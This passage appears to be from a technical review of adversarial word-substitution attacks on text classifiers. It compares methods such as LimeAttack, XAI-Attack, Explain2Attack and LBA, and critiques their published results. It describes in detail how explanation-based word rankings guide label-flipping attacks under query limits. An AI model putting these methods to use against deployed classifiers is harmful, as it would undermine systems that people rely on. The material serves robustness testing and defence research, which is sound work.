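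Bottom-ranked words are also useful because random choices can include top-ranked words, especially in short texts. The "contrived situations" review has eight content words, so a random pair includes at least one of the top two 46% of the time. This makes the top-ranked and random versions more alike than they would be in a long text.

The three versions should use the same kind of change, the same filters, the same number of altered words and similar numbers of candidates per word. If "contrived" has ten permitted synonyms and "cast" has none, a difference in failures may reflect the supply of synonyms rather than the ranking. A tester can avoid this by generating and filtering candidates for every content word in advance, excluding words with too few, and trying the same number for each of the rest. This requires no calls to the tested model if the filters are separate programs. Both LIME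 and the random choice vary between runs, so the tester should repeat the experiment with several random seeds.

The query budget must include the calls that LIME makes. Yoo and colleagues counted the calls for deletion rankings this way and found that changing words in random order succeeded more often at the smallest budgets, because the ranked search was still using its calls to compute the ranking. The ranked search did better at all larger budgets. LIME usually needs more calls than deletion, so it must improve the search more to justify them. Comparing results at equal total budgets tests whether the improvement is large enough. It's also worth reporting results for equal numbers of search calls, excluding those used for the explanation, to test whether the ranking contains useful information.

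### One review from ranking to result

The following test uses the "contrived situations" review. Its scores, coefficients and candidate lists are invented for illustration. The classifier has two labels and scores the original review 0.93 for "negative". The rules allow two changed words, three candidates per word after filtering and 110 calls in total for each version of the test.

LIME uses 100 masked copies. The largest coefficients belong to "contrived" (0.24) and "estranged" (0.17), and the smallest to "situations" (0.02) and "cast" (0.01).

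For "contrived", the candidates from the embeddings are "engineered", "artificial", "fabricated", "artifice" and "phoney". The part-of-speech filter removes "artifice", which is a noun, and the sentence-similarity filter removes "phoney". The remaining three give scores of 0.61, 0.88 and 0.79, so the program keeps "engineered", which has the lowest score. It then tries "alienated", "removed" and "separated" in place of "estranged" and gets 0.63, 0.57 and 0.44. The score for "separated" is below 0.5, so the label flips to positive and the search stops.

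The altered review reads, "The characters, cast in impossibly engineered situations, are totally separated from reality." A person confirms it is still negative, and the tester records a failure with two of 12 words changed, a perturbation rate of 17%. The record should include the original and altered texts, both scores, the LIME settings, the filter thresholds and the number of calls.

| Words chosen | Changes | Final score for "negative" | Calls | Result |
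|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked | "contrived" to "engineered", "estranged" to "separated" | 0.44 | 107 | Fail |
| Random | "characters" to "figures", "totally" to "fully" | 0.81 | 7 | Pass |
| Bottom-ranked | "cast" to "placed", "situations" to "circumstances" | 0.91 | 107 | Pass |

A pass means the search found no failure under these rules. The final scores are worth keeping because the labels alone would not show the drop from 0.93 to 0.81 for the random pair.

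The table compares the versions fairly on search effort, since each spent six calls on replacements. If total budgets are equal instead, the random version still has 103 calls left and should keep drawing new pairs. The eight content words form 28 pairs, and at six calls per pair the full budget covers 18 of them, so the random version has a 64% chance of trying "contrived" and "estranged" together without a LIME explanation. Spending 100 calls on LIME is hard to justify for a text this short.

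## Does LIME choose better words than simpler rankings?

When the tester can see the model's scores, published comparisons conflict on whether LIME picks better words than deletion, which needs far fewer model calls. Deletion stops working if the model returns only labels, but Zhu and colleagues found that LIME picked better words than random selection did in that setting.

### Score access

Chai, Liang and colleagues (2023) make the case for LIME in *Additive Feature Attribution Explainable Methods to Craft Adversarial Attacks for Text Classification*. Their attack, XATA, ranks words with LIME or SHAP and then replaces them. They argue that gradients often fail to capture a word's direction, presumably whether it raises or lowers the score, and that deletion works poorly for words whose effects overlap, as in "great and wonderful film".

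XATA outperformed gradient and deletion attacks on reviews of films, businesses and products. It also outperformed them on three regression tasks, in which the model predicts a number, such as how hard a passage is to read. According to an abstract of the 2021 version on ScienceGate's *sensitivity estimation* page, the targets were BERT and three smaller networks, and better explanation methods, such as SHAP, made the attacks more effective.

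Zhu and colleagues found no gain from using LIME. They replaced the deletion ranking in a score-based attack with LIME and ran both versions on short film reviews.

| Target model | Accuracy left, deletion | Accuracy left, LIME | Words changed, deletion | Words changed, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 1.0% | 1.0% | 11.9% | 12.4% |
| LSTM | 0.6% | 0.6% | 12.3% | 12.8% |
| BERT | 8.2% | 8.1% | 16.3% | 17.4% |

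The CNN (convolutional neural network) and the LSTM (long short-term memory network, a recurrent design) are small classifiers. In the original table, the first two columns of figures are headed "attack success rate", which is almost certainly a mistake. A 1% success rate would make this attack far weaker than LimeAttack, which fooled the same CNN on 49.9% of texts without seeing any scores. The figures look like the accuracy that remains after an attack. When Hossam and colleagues ran TextFooler on the same dataset, the remaining accuracy was 1.5% for a CNN, 2.1% for an LSTM and 13.6% for BERT.

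Read that way, both versions succeed on about 90% of the reviews that BERT had labelled correctly, and on nearly all of them for the other two models. Success rates this high leave little room for the rankings to differ, so the share of words changed is the better measure. Deletion changes a slightly smaller share than LIME for each model. The reviews average 18 words, so the gap of 1.1 percentage points for BERT means that LIME changes about one extra word in every five reviews. Zhu and colleagues do not report how many masked copies LIME used here, and using few would put it at a disadvantage.

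Text length may explain part of the disagreement with XATA. The long film reviews in IMDB, one of XATA's datasets, average 215 words. A favourable review of that length praises the film many times, so deleting any one word may barely change the model's score. A method that removes many words at once, such as LIME, may find important words that single deletions miss. The two comparisons also differ in design, because Zhu and colleagues changed only the ranking, whereas XATA was compared with complete attacks that may have used other synonyms or filters.

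Whether a better ranking helps also depends on the search that uses it. TextFooler's greedy search rejects any change that does not immediately lower the score, so LIME's advantage on overlapping words may never appear in its results.

### Learning the ranking on another model

Ranking words with LIME takes more computation than ranking them by deletion. Explain2Attack instead reduces the computation by ranking words with a network trained on a related domain, for example Yelp reviews when the target classifies film reviews. Hossam and colleagues train this network, called the selector, together with a second one. The selector picks a fixed number of words from each text, and the second network predicts the label from those words alone. The attack uses only the selector, and its replacement stage follows TextFooler's.

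On IMDB, the learned ranking did about as much damage as deletion with somewhat fewer calls:

| Target model | Accuracy left, deletion | Accuracy left, learned | Calls, deletion | Calls, learned | Words changed, deletion | Words changed, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 11.88% | 11.32% | 981 | 874 | 18.7 | 22.0 |
| CNN | 0.60% | 0.61% | 444 | 405 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| LSTM | 0.04% | 0.06% | 500 | 441 | 7.6 | 11.3 |

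Ranking words by deletion takes one model call per word, so dropping that step should save about 215 calls on a typical IMDB review, but the attacks saved only 40 to 107. The replacement stage must have used the rest. On the short film reviews, where the expected saving is 20 calls, the attack saved three or four on the smaller models and used two or three extra calls on BERT.

Explain2Attack changed more words than TextFooler in all eight combinations of model and dataset, including 57% more for the CNN on IMDB. Its learned ranking therefore seems to put less sensitive words near the top, so the search has to go further down the list. Hossam and colleagues measure efficiency in calls per changed word, and their method does better on this measure, but an attack can improve that ratio simply by changing more words. They also report results only for the best-performing substitute dataset for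 each target, which an attacker could not identify in advance.

*Improved and Efficient Text Adversarial Attacks Using Target Information*, a follow-up by Hossam, Le and colleagues (2021), trains the selector to imitate the target's scores. The average number of calls fell in three of four cases, for example from 403 to 346 for the CNN on IMDB, but rose from 440 to 653 for the LSTM. These averages exclude the calls used for training. In a second variant, the selector learned from the target's scores on 5,000 test texts, and the CNN attack on IMDB then took 20 fewer calls per text. An attacker would have to attack about 250 texts to save as many calls as the training used. A learned ranking is therefore worth considering for a large batch of long texts, but not for a few short ones.

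### What labels alone can show

If the sentiment model in the running example returns only labels, it labels the phrase positive unless both "great" and "wonderful" are missing, when the score is 0.40. Deleting one word never flips the label, so deletion gives all four words of the phrase an importance of zero.

LIME can still separate them. If we code positive as 1 and negative as 0 and fit the linear formula to the four combinations with equal weights, the average label is 1 with "great" present and 0.5 without it, so its coefficient is 0.5. The same holds for "wonderful". Each coefficient was 0.275 when we fitted the formula to the scores. Using labels turns the drop from 0.95 to 0.40 into a drop from 1 to 0, but the words keep the same order, so the tester doesn't need the scores here.

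The method can't rank words if no masked copy flips the label. Suppose a more confident model gives the phrase without its adjectives a score of 0.60. The model then labels every combination positive, so every coefficient is zero and the ranking is whatever order the sorting routine happens to produce. Using the scores instead of the labels would still give each adjective 0.175.

Chance can produce the same failure. If LIME masks each word with a probability of one half, each copy of the four-word phrase has a one in four chance of losing both adjectives. With four copies, there is a 32% chance that none loses both. With 18 copies of an 18-word review, that risk falls to about 0.6% if either of two words is enough to keep the label, but it is 56% if any one of five words is enough. The ranking is thus least informative on the texts where the model has the most support for its answer. It may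 also fail on a whole class, because if a classifier labels nearly empty texts positive, masking words may never turn a positive review negative.

A tester can catch this by counting how many copies changed the label. If none did, it's better to draw more copies, or to choose words at random and record that the ranking was empty.

### How LimeAttack works

LimeAttack (Zhu et al., AAAI 2024) applies this idea when queries to the target model are tightly limited. It filters out function words, runs LIME on the target's labels, and goes through the remaining words in order of their coefficients.

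For each word, the program takes up to 50 of the nearest synonyms in counter-fitted embeddings. A beam search keeps up to ten altered texts at each step and stops when it finds one that flips the label. A success must change less than 10% of the words, so a text of 11 to 20 words can have only one change and a shorter text can have none.

LIME can contribute only so much when the rules allow just one word of a short review to change. Knowing that two adjectives together support the label is of little use if the attack can't change both. The attack has to find a word that, when replaced with a synonym, changes the model's prediction by itself, and masking experiments measure that only indirectly.

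The choice of the first word matters a great deal at a budget of 100 calls. An 18-word review uses 18 calls for masked copies, which leaves 82. If each word has the full 50 candidates, those calls cover every candidate for the top-ranked word and 32 for the next, so a bad first choice could use up more than half of the 82 calls.

LimeAttack's competitors at the time, HLBB, TextHoaxer and LeapAttack, started with random replacements instead of a word ranking. They replaced words until the label flipped, then tried to bring the text back towards the original while keeping the wrong label. HLBB does this with a genetic algorithm, while TextHoaxer and LeapAttack treat each replacement as a movement in the space of word vectors and look for a better direction. Zhu and colleagues argue that the random start wastes model calls and limits the quality of the result.

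### Results at 100 calls

The main experiments cover seven datasets, 1,000 texts from each, and average five runs with different random seeds. Four datasets involve classification: two of film reviews (MR and SST-2), one of news items and one of Yahoo questions. The other three involve natural language inference. These are the success rates against BERT:

| Dataset | LimeAttack | Best rival | TextHacker |
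|---|---|---|---|
| MR, film reviews | 29.2% | 27.0% (TextHoaxer) | 26.5% |
| SST-2, film reviews | 27.8% | 26.1% (LeapAttack) | 25.4% |
| AG, news | 14.6% | 13.7% (LeapAttack) | 12.9% |
| Yahoo, questions | 37.4% | 36.3% (HLBB) | 31.3% |
| SNLI, inference | 29.1% | 28.3% (LeapAttack) | 22.8% |
| MNLI matched, inference | 49.7% | 49.1% (LeapAttack) | 38.2% |
| MNLI mismatched, inference | 56.3% | 56.0% (LeapAttack) | 44.3% |

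LimeAttack also had the highest success rate against the CNN and the LSTM on all four classification datasets. It therefore ranked first in all 15 comparisons, but its lead over the next-best method was small, between 0.3 and 2.8 percentage points. On MR, its 2.2-point lead over TextHoaxer amounts to 22 reviews in 1,000.

Some of these leads could be due to chance. For the 12 classification comparisons, Zhu and colleagues report p-values, which estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. Against the best rival, only five of the 12 p-values are below the conventional 0.05 threshold. The p-value is 0.067 for BERT on MR and 0.42 for BERT on Yahoo. Still, the results consistently lean in the same direction, so a tiny average advantage is more likely than none.

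The texts from LimeAttack's successful attacks are also less similar to the originals. The MR reviews it altered to fool BERT score 94.8 out of 100 for similarity, as measured by a sentence encoder, compared with about 97.1 for HLBB, TextHoaxer and LeapAttack. Unlike LimeAttack, those three optimise similarity during the search, so some of LimeAttack's lead may come from accepting looser synonyms.

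With a larger budget, the other methods mostly catch up with LimeAttack on longer texts. In an appendix table covering seven combinations of model and dataset, LimeAttack leads in four, all on film reviews, and ties in one. It trails slightly in the other two, the LSTM on news and BERT on Yahoo questions (66.0% against 67.2%).

Zhu and colleagues also compared LimeAttack, run without a query limit, with attacks that use the model's scores. Its success rate was higher than TextFooler's in four of seven cases, equal in one and lower in two, but it needed three to 21 times as many calls. Against BERT on MR, LimeAttack succeeded on 47.6% of reviews with an average of 821 calls, while TextFooler succeeded on 46.5% with 51. A tester who can get scores therefore has little reason to work from labels alone.

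### How much of the result comes from the ranking

One experiment kept LimeAttack's search but chose the words at random, using BERT and a budget of 1,000 calls. This is more relevant than a comparison between complete attacks, which doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking because LimeAttack also differs from the other attacks in its starting point and search.

| | MR, random | MR, LIME | SST-2, random | SST-2, LIME |
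|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 30.1% | 39.3% | 32.1% | 36.5% |
| Words changed | 6.1% | 5.6% | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Average calls | 157 | 153 | 148 | 133 |

This comparison is the best evidence that LIME finds useful words when only labels are available. LIME succeeded on 9.2 more reviews per hundred than the random order on MR and 4.4 more on SST-2 (the paper's text gives the SST-2 gap as 6%, which does not match its table). LIME also used fewer model calls on MR, 153 compared with 157 for the random order. About 18 of those 153 calls went to masked copies for the ranking, and the search itself took about 135.

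The experiment has two gaps. First, it used ten times the budget of the main tests, and at 100 calls the masked copies take a much larger share. Yoo and colleagues found that random order beat deletion rankings at the smallest budgets for this reason. Second, random order is a weak baseline, because a tester could try adjectives first, or words from a published list of sentiment terms, without using any calls on the ranking. Zhu and colleagues did not include such a list, which would probably do well on film reviews.

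LimeAttack's beam search uses a mixed rule to choose which texts to keep. Replacing it with a simpler rule lowered the attack's success rate on MR from 39.3% to between 31.5% and 35.8%. The ranking and the selection rule therefore contribute similar amounts to the success rate, so LimeAttack's small lead over other attacks can't be credited to LIME alone.

LIME itself is replaceable. When Zhu and colleagues computed the importance scores with SHAP or a decision tree instead, the results hardly moved under a tight budget:

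| Ranking method | CNN on MR, small budget | BERT on SST-2, small budget | CNN on MR, large budget | BERT on SST-2, large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 49.9% | 27.8% | 59.4% | 42.5% |
| SHAP | 49.7% | 27.7% | 61.2% | 44.3% |
| Decision tree | 50.1% | 27.9% | 61.6% | 44.1% |

With the larger budget, LIME falls about two points behind both. This agrees with the earlier XATA finding that SHAP produces more effective attacks. Zhu and colleagues chose LIME because it is simpler and needs less computation, which is a sensible reason at 100 calls but weaker at 2,000.

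### Problems in the LimeAttack set-up

Three details of the published method do not fit together, and anyone who reimplements it should settle them first.

LimeAttack uses a kernel width of 25. That width makes sense in the public LIME package, which multiplies distances by 100, but the formula that Zhu and colleagues print has no such factor and uses cosine similarity, which is at most 1 here. The weight of a masked copy is then exp(−d²/625), which lies between 0.998 and 1, so all copies count almost equally. The formula also puts similarity where LIME has distance, so the copies closest to the original would get very slightly less weight instead of more. If the program follows the formula, LimeAttack fits an essentially unweighted surrogate. That may do no harm, because with 18 copies, a kernel that discounted the heavily masked ones would give little weight to most of the copies that flip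 the label.

LimeAttack makes one masked copy per token, which conflicts with its limit of 100 calls. The Yahoo texts average 151 words, so the ranking alone would exceed the limit on a typical text. The printed examples suggest that the program does make one copy per token on shorter texts. One Yahoo question of 36 words took 39 calls and another of 42 words took 45, which leaves three calls for the search in each case. Zhu and colleagues do not explain what happens to longer texts. The program may stop at some maximum number of copies, or all the Yahoo successes may come from the shorter questions.

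The budget labels also differ between tables. One appendix table lists success rates of 59.4% for the CNN on MR and 42.5% for BERT on SST-2 under a budget of 1,000, and another lists the same rates under 2,000. The random-word experiment, also labelled 1,000, gives 36.5% for BERT on SST-2, so the 42.5% probably comes from a budget of 2,000. The small-budget results in the comparison with SHAP are labelled 1,000 but are identical to the main results at 100 calls. These inconsistencies don't change the ranking of methods within any table, but they mean a reader can't plot LimeAttack's success against its budget from the published tables.

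### Whether the altered texts keep their labels

When a ranking directs the search to the words carrying the sentiment, replacing those words can change what the text says. Zhu and colleagues had two judges rate each of 200 altered MR reviews that fooled BERT. On a five-point scale, similarity to the original averaged 4.5, and fluency fell only from 4.4 to 4.1. The judges' sentiment labels matched the official ones for 76.7% of the altered reviews and 81.2% of the originals.

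The drop of 4.5 points is modest, so most of the attack's successes are probably real errors by the model. But the judges disagreed with the official label on almost a quarter of the altered reviews, and some of the printed examples show why. In a review promising that people outside show business "will enjoy a close look", LimeAttack changed "enjoy" to "recieve" (spelled that way) and "look" to "glanced". The CNN switched from positive to negative, which is hard to call a mistake because the only clearly positive word was gone. In another review, "inventive filmmaker" became "contrivance filmmaker". The swap of "astounding" for "staggering", which fooled BERT, is a much fairer test.

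### Learning importance during the search

Calls to the model on masked copies of a text can never produce an adversarial example themselves. TextHacker, a label-only attack from 2022, avoids these calls. As Zhu and colleagues describe it, TextHacker keeps a table of word importance, updates it from the history of its own attack and uses it to guide a local search. Each call therefore both tests a possible adversarial example and helps estimate word importance. The table records the effect of replacing a word, which is closer to what the attacker wants to know than the effect of masking it, but the table is uninformative at the start of the attack.

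At 100 calls, that weakness seems to matter. TextHacker nearly matched LimeAttack against the CNN on MR (49.4% to 49.9%) but trailed by up to 12 points on the inference datasets. It also changed more words in most comparisons, for example 6.5% against LimeAttack's 5.9% for BERT on MR. The two attacks differ in too many other ways for these results to isolate the effect of their rankings.

Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, object to choosing one position at a time. They argue that most label-only attacks pick a position, fix its replacement and never return to it. Each step leaves fewer combinations to search, and the attack may rule out the best one early, as a greedy search does with "great and wonderful film".

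Their attack, also called LBA, begins with random replacements that flip the label and restores as many original words as it can. It then repeats a short cycle:

1. Pick one of the changed positions at random and propose another synonym for it.
2. Estimate how promising the new text is, without calling the target model.
3. If the estimate passes a partly random threshold, send the text to the target and record the label.
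4. If the label is still wrong, try to restore more of the original words.

The estimate multiplies two terms. One measures quality, a weighted mix of similarity, number of changes, grammar and fluency. The other measures the importance of the position, which LBA learns from its own successes:

Aⱼ = exp(fⱼ) / Σ exp(fₜ)

Here fⱼ is the number of times position j has been among the changes that flipped the label, and the sum runs over all positions. The exponential magnifies small differences, so a position with five flips gets 20 times the importance of one with two. A few chance flips early on could therefore bias the search for some time. The random threshold limits this by occasionally letting through texts with a low estimate.

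Guo and colleagues tested LBA against BERT on 500 texts from each of four datasets. They gave all the label-only attacks the same random start, so the success rates are identical and the comparison is of how much of the text each attack changed. With 100 calls on MR, LBA changed 12.4% of the words, compared with 16.2% for the best rival. The gap was much wider on long texts. With 400 calls on IMDB, LBA changed 4.2% and its closest rival 14.1%.

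The learned importance ranking helps LBA even though the method is designed to avoid a fixed order of words. With the importance term, 28.8% of the texts that LBA sent to the target flipped the label, and LBA changed 14.0% of the words. Without it, the figures were 21.8% and 16.6%. The heading of this experiment gives a budget of 100 calls, but the results for the full method match those for 50 calls in the main table.

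The LBA paper doesn't test against LimeAttack, and the published figures for the two methods aren't comparable. On MR with 100 calls, LBA succeeds 93.6% of the time and LimeAttack 29.2%, but LBA has no limit on the number of changed words. It changes 12.4% of the words on average, and if that is typical, most of its successes would break LimeAttack's 10% limit. The LBA paper's objection also applies only partly to LimeAttack, which visits the words in a fixed order but keeps several altered texts at each step. LBA can also miss sensitive words, because it only revisits positions that its random start changed.

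Random replacement, the shared starting point in these experiments, flipped BERT's label on 90.7% of MR reviews within 50 calls, with a part-of-speech check but no ranking. TextFooler, which used scores and a deletion ranking but had stricter filters, flipped 13.7% within 50 calls and 51.9% within 100. When the number of changes is unlimited, ranking is therefore mainly useful for keeping that number low.

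Changing fewer words also makes the altered text more likely to be a valid test. Ten volunteers labelled 50 of LBA's altered texts from each of two datasets. Their labels were correct for 90.6% of the long IMDB reviews, but for only 70.4% of the short MR reviews, where a larger share of the words had changed. For the other attacks, between 62.8% and 67.5% of the labels on MR were correct.

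## Can explanations of many examples reveal words that mislead a model on new texts?

An explanation of one text ranks only the words in that text. If a sentiment classifier has wrongly learned that "strain" signals a bad review, explaining a favourable review that doesn't contain "strain" won't reveal the error. A tester can look for such words by explaining the model's outputs on many texts, collecting the words that stand out and trying them in other texts. The aim is to find errors in what the model has learned, which may affect thousands of texts.

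Researchers call this kind of wrong lesson a shortcut, meaning a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has little to do with what the label means. The word "posting" was a shortcut in the newsgroup classifier. *XAI-Attack* (Bayer, Neiczer and colleagues, 2024) presents a method of the same name that searches for shortcuts and then retrains the model to stop using them.

### How XAI-Attack works

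XAI-Attack needs only the model's predicted labels and a set of labelled texts held out from training. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on the held-out texts and separate its errors from its correct answers.
2. Explain each error with LIME and take the word that pushed hardest towards the wrong label.
3. Filter out words that really do signal that label.
4. Insert each remaining word into the texts that the model classified correctly, normally at the very beginning. If the label flips, the new text counts as an adversarial example.

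The method starts from errors because shortcuts are most likely to show up there. Bayer and colleagues give the example of "like", which is good evidence of a positive review in "I like this film" but none in "a film like this". A model that ignores the difference will sometimes mislabel a negative review as positive.

The third step is the hardest to automate, and Bayer and colleagues tried two filters for it. The indicator filter also runs LIME on the correct predictions, and discards a word if it explains more than 1% of the texts in a class. The count filter discards a word if inserting it flips the predictions for more than 30% of the texts in a class, on the assumption that a word with such a large effect must carry real meaning.

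Both filters make mistakes. On film reviews, the indicator filter let through "terrific", "charmless" and "bored", which the researchers had to set aside by hand when looking for neutral words. A word like "charmless" is clear evidence of sentiment but rare, so it probably appears in the explanations of too few texts to reach the 1% threshold. The count filter has the opposite problem of removing the worst shortcuts, because they also flip many labels.

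### The case of "strain"

One experiment used DistilBERT and the SST-2 film reviews. Bayer and colleagues held out 10% of the training data, which comes to about 6,700 texts, and applied XAI-Attack with LIME and the indicator filter. These are some of the words it found:

| Inserted word | Change of label | Texts flipped | Negative training texts with the word | Positive training texts with the word |
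|---|---|---|---|---|
| strain | positive to negative | 1,511 | 70 | 36 |
| slaps | positive to negative | 849 | 52 | 23 |
| pedestrian | positive to negative | 778 | 13 | 3 |
| earnest | negative to positive | 397 | 42 | 96 |
| innocence | negative to positive | 346 | 17 | 28 |
| provides | negative to positive | 260 | 3 | 63 |

Adding "strain" to the start of a text flipped the model's prediction for 1,511 texts, more than a fifth of the held-out set. The count filter would almost certainly have discarded this word, since 1,511 texts are more than 30% of the positive class unless that class makes up three quarters of the data.

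A tester could look for shortcuts with less computation by counting how often each word appears with each label. The table suggests that counting would give a different list. "Provides" is the most lopsided of the six words, with 95% of its training texts positive, yet it flipped the fewest labels. "Strain" flipped the most, though only 66% of the texts containing it are negative. Counting finds coincidences in the data but doesn't measure how heavily the model relies on each one.

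Bayer and colleagues describe these words as neutral in meaning. That is fair for "provides" but doubtful for "pedestrian", which usually means dull in a film review. A model that treats "pedestrian" as criticism has learned something true, even if one word shouldn't outweigh the rest of the review.

### Tests on people and other models

Two annotators labelled 100 original and 100 altered texts for each task to check whether the altered texts keep their labels. Bayer and colleagues also gave the altered texts to three other models trained on the same data. The tasks besides SST-2 are QQP (whether two questions from the website Quora have the same meaning), QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question), and RTE and MNLI (both natural language inference tasks). All figures are percentages of answers that match the original label.

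| Task | People, original texts | People, altered texts | Second DistilBERT, altered texts | BERT, altered texts | RoBERTa, altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 87.9 | 75.3 | 19.4 | 34.2 | 61.8 |
| QQP | 85.5 | 73.4 | 33.0 | 47.7 | 76.5 |
| QNLI | 89.9 | 78.4 | 38.6 | 60.9 | 69.6 |
| RTE | 91.5 | 96.0 | 61.4 | 68.8 | 42.9 |
| MNLI matched | 79.8 | 78.3 | 26.7 | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| MNLI mismatched | 76.3 | 83.3 | 27.1 | 36.7 | 60.6 |

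On SST-2, QQP and QNLI, human accuracy is 12 to 13 points lower on the altered texts than on the originals. Bayer and colleagues' conclusion that the altered texts are of very high quality and change the meaning in only a few cases is therefore too generous for these three datasets. The originals and the altered texts were separate samples, so chance could explain one such gap, but it is less likely to explain three of about the same size.

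The printed examples include both valid and invalid tests. Putting "enjoy" in front of "not only unfunny, but downright repellent" leaves the review plainly negative, but the classifier labeled it positive. Putting "enjoy" in front of "but it could have been worse" arguably makes the text positive. One QQP pair consists of "What is abstract class and methods?" and the same question about Java. Adding "Java" to the first question makes the two true duplicates, so the classifier was right to change its answer. Adding "Java" to the second question, which already mentions it, doesn't change the question's meaning, but the classifier still changed its answer.

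Even so, people agreed with the label on three quarters of the altered SST-2 texts. The attacked model misclassified all the altered texts, because XAI-Attack keeps only those that the model gets wrong. Most of these errors are therefore real failures.

The transfer results are strongest on SST-2. The second DistilBERT labeled only 19.4% of the altered texts correctly, although this kind of model gets about 90% of ordinary SST-2 reviews right. BERT got 34% of the altered texts right and RoBERTa 62%. Models trained on the same reviews seem to learn many of the same shortcuts, as we'd expect if the shortcuts come partly from the data.

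Transfer is less clear on other tasks. RoBERTa matched the QQP labels more often than the annotators did, so its remaining mismatches are weak evidence of a flaw in the model. On RTE, DistilBERT classifies only 58.8% of ordinary texts correctly, so its 61.4% accuracy on altered texts isn't a drop.

### Does training on the examples help?

Bayer and colleagues then added the adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to DistilBERT's training data and tested the new model on Adversarial GLUE, a collection of altered texts that people have checked. The largest gain was on QQP, where accuracy rose from 0.551 to 0.782.

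The QQP test set is tiny. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, count 78 question pairs in the development set that Bayer and colleagues used, and Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Adversarial GLUE* gives the same number. The rise is therefore from 43 correct answers to 61, a gain of 18. Converting the other accuracies in the same way gives the following numbers of correct answers:

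| Examples added to training | QQP (of 78) | RTE (of 81) | SST-2 (of 148) | QNLI (of 148) | MNLI matched (of 121) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 47 | 48 | 88 | 44 |
| XAI-Attack with LIME, no filter | 61 | 65 | 68 | 97 | 70 |
| XAI-Attack with LIME, indicator filter | 57 | 52 | 67 | 93 | 71 |
| XAI-Attack with SHAP, no filter | 44 | 38 | 58 | 75 | 45 |
| BAE | 58 | 44 | 66 | 84 | 59 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 48 | 45 | 63 | 94 | 60 |

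A gain of 18 in 78 is too large to attribute to the choice of test items. But retraining the same model with a different random seed can also shift its accuracy, and the published table has one figure per method, with no range over repeated runs. BAE, which doesn't use LIME, gained 15, so the evidence for LIME over BAE on QQP is a difference of three question pairs. On RTE the gap is much wider, at 21.

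The retrained model was still poor in absolute terms. On SST-2 it classified 68 of 148 texts correctly (46%), which is worse than chance. This is possible because the test set consists largely of texts selected because they fooled similar models.

Replacing LIME with SHAP removed most of the benefit. The SHAP version got one more answer right on QQP and did worse on RTE and QNLI than training without extra examples. This is surprising, because Zhu and colleagues found almost no difference between the two explainers in LimeAttack, and Chai and colleagues favoured SHAP. Bayer and colleagues observe that the words SHAP picked had little to do with the labels, but XAI-Attack is designed to find neutral words. The SHAP words may have flipped fewer texts and so produced fewer training examples. The comparison doesn't hold the number of examples fixed, so it doesn't show whether the difference came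 from the quality of the words or the amount of extra training.

The experiment also lacks a control that would show whether LIME matters. One version is labelled "random insertion", but in the published code, PEASEC's *XAI-Attack*, that option changes only where the word goes, and the word still comes from LIME. BAE and BERT-ATTACK choose words without LIME, but they also change the texts in other ways. No version put random vocabulary words, or words that merely appear more often with one label, at the start of the same texts. Doing so might produce much of the same gain, since any training example with a stray word in front makes the model less sensitive to stray words.

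The training and test texts also overlap. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) consists mostly of altered versions of texts from the ordinary GLUE development sets. Bayer and colleagues trained on those same development sets and made their adversarial examples from them. This doesn't invalidate the comparison outright, because the baseline model was trained on the original texts too. But the XAI-Attack model may have been trained on the same text many times, with different words in front and always with the correct label, before being tested on another version of it. Some of the improvement could therefore come from memorizing particular texts. Making the adversarial examples from other texts would show whether it did.

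The training slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary GLUE tasks, by 0.1 points on SST-2, 1.1 on QQP and QNLI, and 1.8 on RTE. Bayer and colleagues suggest that this is because the same shortcuts work on the ordinary test data. The word "strain", for instance, appears in three negative SST-2 validation reviews and no positive ones, so a model gains nothing there by no longer relying on it. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by adding positive reviews that contain the word.

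### One ranking for a whole dataset

XAI-Attack collects words from the model's errors. A simpler approach is to explain a sample of all the texts, average each word's score within each class, and use these averages as a fixed ranking for every later text. In *Rigorous Evaluation*, Gniewkowski (2025) describes an attack of this kind, which he and his colleagues first published in 2023 as "Do Not Trust Me".

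Gniewkowski attacked BERT classifiers for three English datasets and two Polish ones, using a method that requires access to the models' output scores. He set aside 10% of each test set, computed SHAP values on it, and averaged them to rank words. In each remaining text, the program found the highest-ranked words and replaced them with synonyms, dropped letters from them at random, or deleted them. It did not change names of people, places or organisations.

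An attack succeeded if at least one altered version fooled the model and had a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more to the original, as measured by a sentence encoder. The comparison included TextFooler and TextBugger, an older attack that mixes word swaps with misspellings:

| Dataset | TextFooler | TextBugger | Pooled SHAP, synonyms | Pooled SHAP, dropped letters | Pooled SHAP, deleted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
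| AG News, English news topics | 16.68% | 17.46% | 2.27% | 4.25% | 2.99% |
| Wiki_PL, Polish encyclopedia topics | 0.34% | 2.56% | 2.94% | 9.45% | 10.80% |
| Enron, English spam | 0.72% | 0.89% | 0.72% | 1.50% | 1.33% |
| IMDB, English film reviews | 4.33% | 4.39% | 4.28% | 11.89% | 12.22% |
| Multi_Emo, Polish sentiment | 1.34% | 1.75% | 1.13% | 5.25% | 4.02% |

The best version of the pooled attack on each dataset did better than both competing methods on four datasets. On Wiki_PL, its success rate was roughly 3,100% higher than TextFooler's. The increase is so large because TextFooler succeeded on only nine of the 2,657 test texts, while the pooled attack succeeded on 287. If TextFooler had succeeded on nine more, the increase would have fallen to about 1,500%, although TextFooler would still have failed on more than 99% of the texts. On IMDB, the pooled attack's success rate was 7.9 percentage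 points higher than TextFooler's, compared with 10.5 points on Wiki_PL, but the relative increase was only about 180% because TextFooler's success rate was already 4.33%.

TextFooler's low score on Wiki_PL has likely causes unrelated to word rankings. It tends to change more words per text, so the similarity threshold removes more of its successes. Polish words also change form with grammar, and Gniewkowski adapted his own synonym search to handle this.

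The choice of perturbation explains much of the rest. The synonym version, the closest match to TextFooler, was clearly ahead of it only on Wiki_PL. It tied on Enron, was slightly behind on IMDB and Multi_Emo, and far behind on AG News. The large gains came from dropping letters and deleting words, which TextFooler doesn't do. Deletion is also the riskiest change. In a survey on AG News, 70 participants made 723 comparisons of original and altered texts. They judged 54% of the deletion versions to have changed, compared with 43% for TextFooler and 24% for TextBugger.

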